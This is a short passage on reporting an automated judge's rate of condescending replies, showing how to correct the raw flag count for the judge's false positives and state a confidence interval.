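For the condescension example, the main part could be this short: "The judge flagged 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies. It also flagged 26 of 250 replies that trained readers had called courteous. After correction, we estimate that 1.8% of replies are condescending, with a 95% interval from 0 to 6.5% that includes uncertainty about the judge's errors." Readers can see from this that condescension is probably uncommon and that the evaluator has not shown that it occurs at all.
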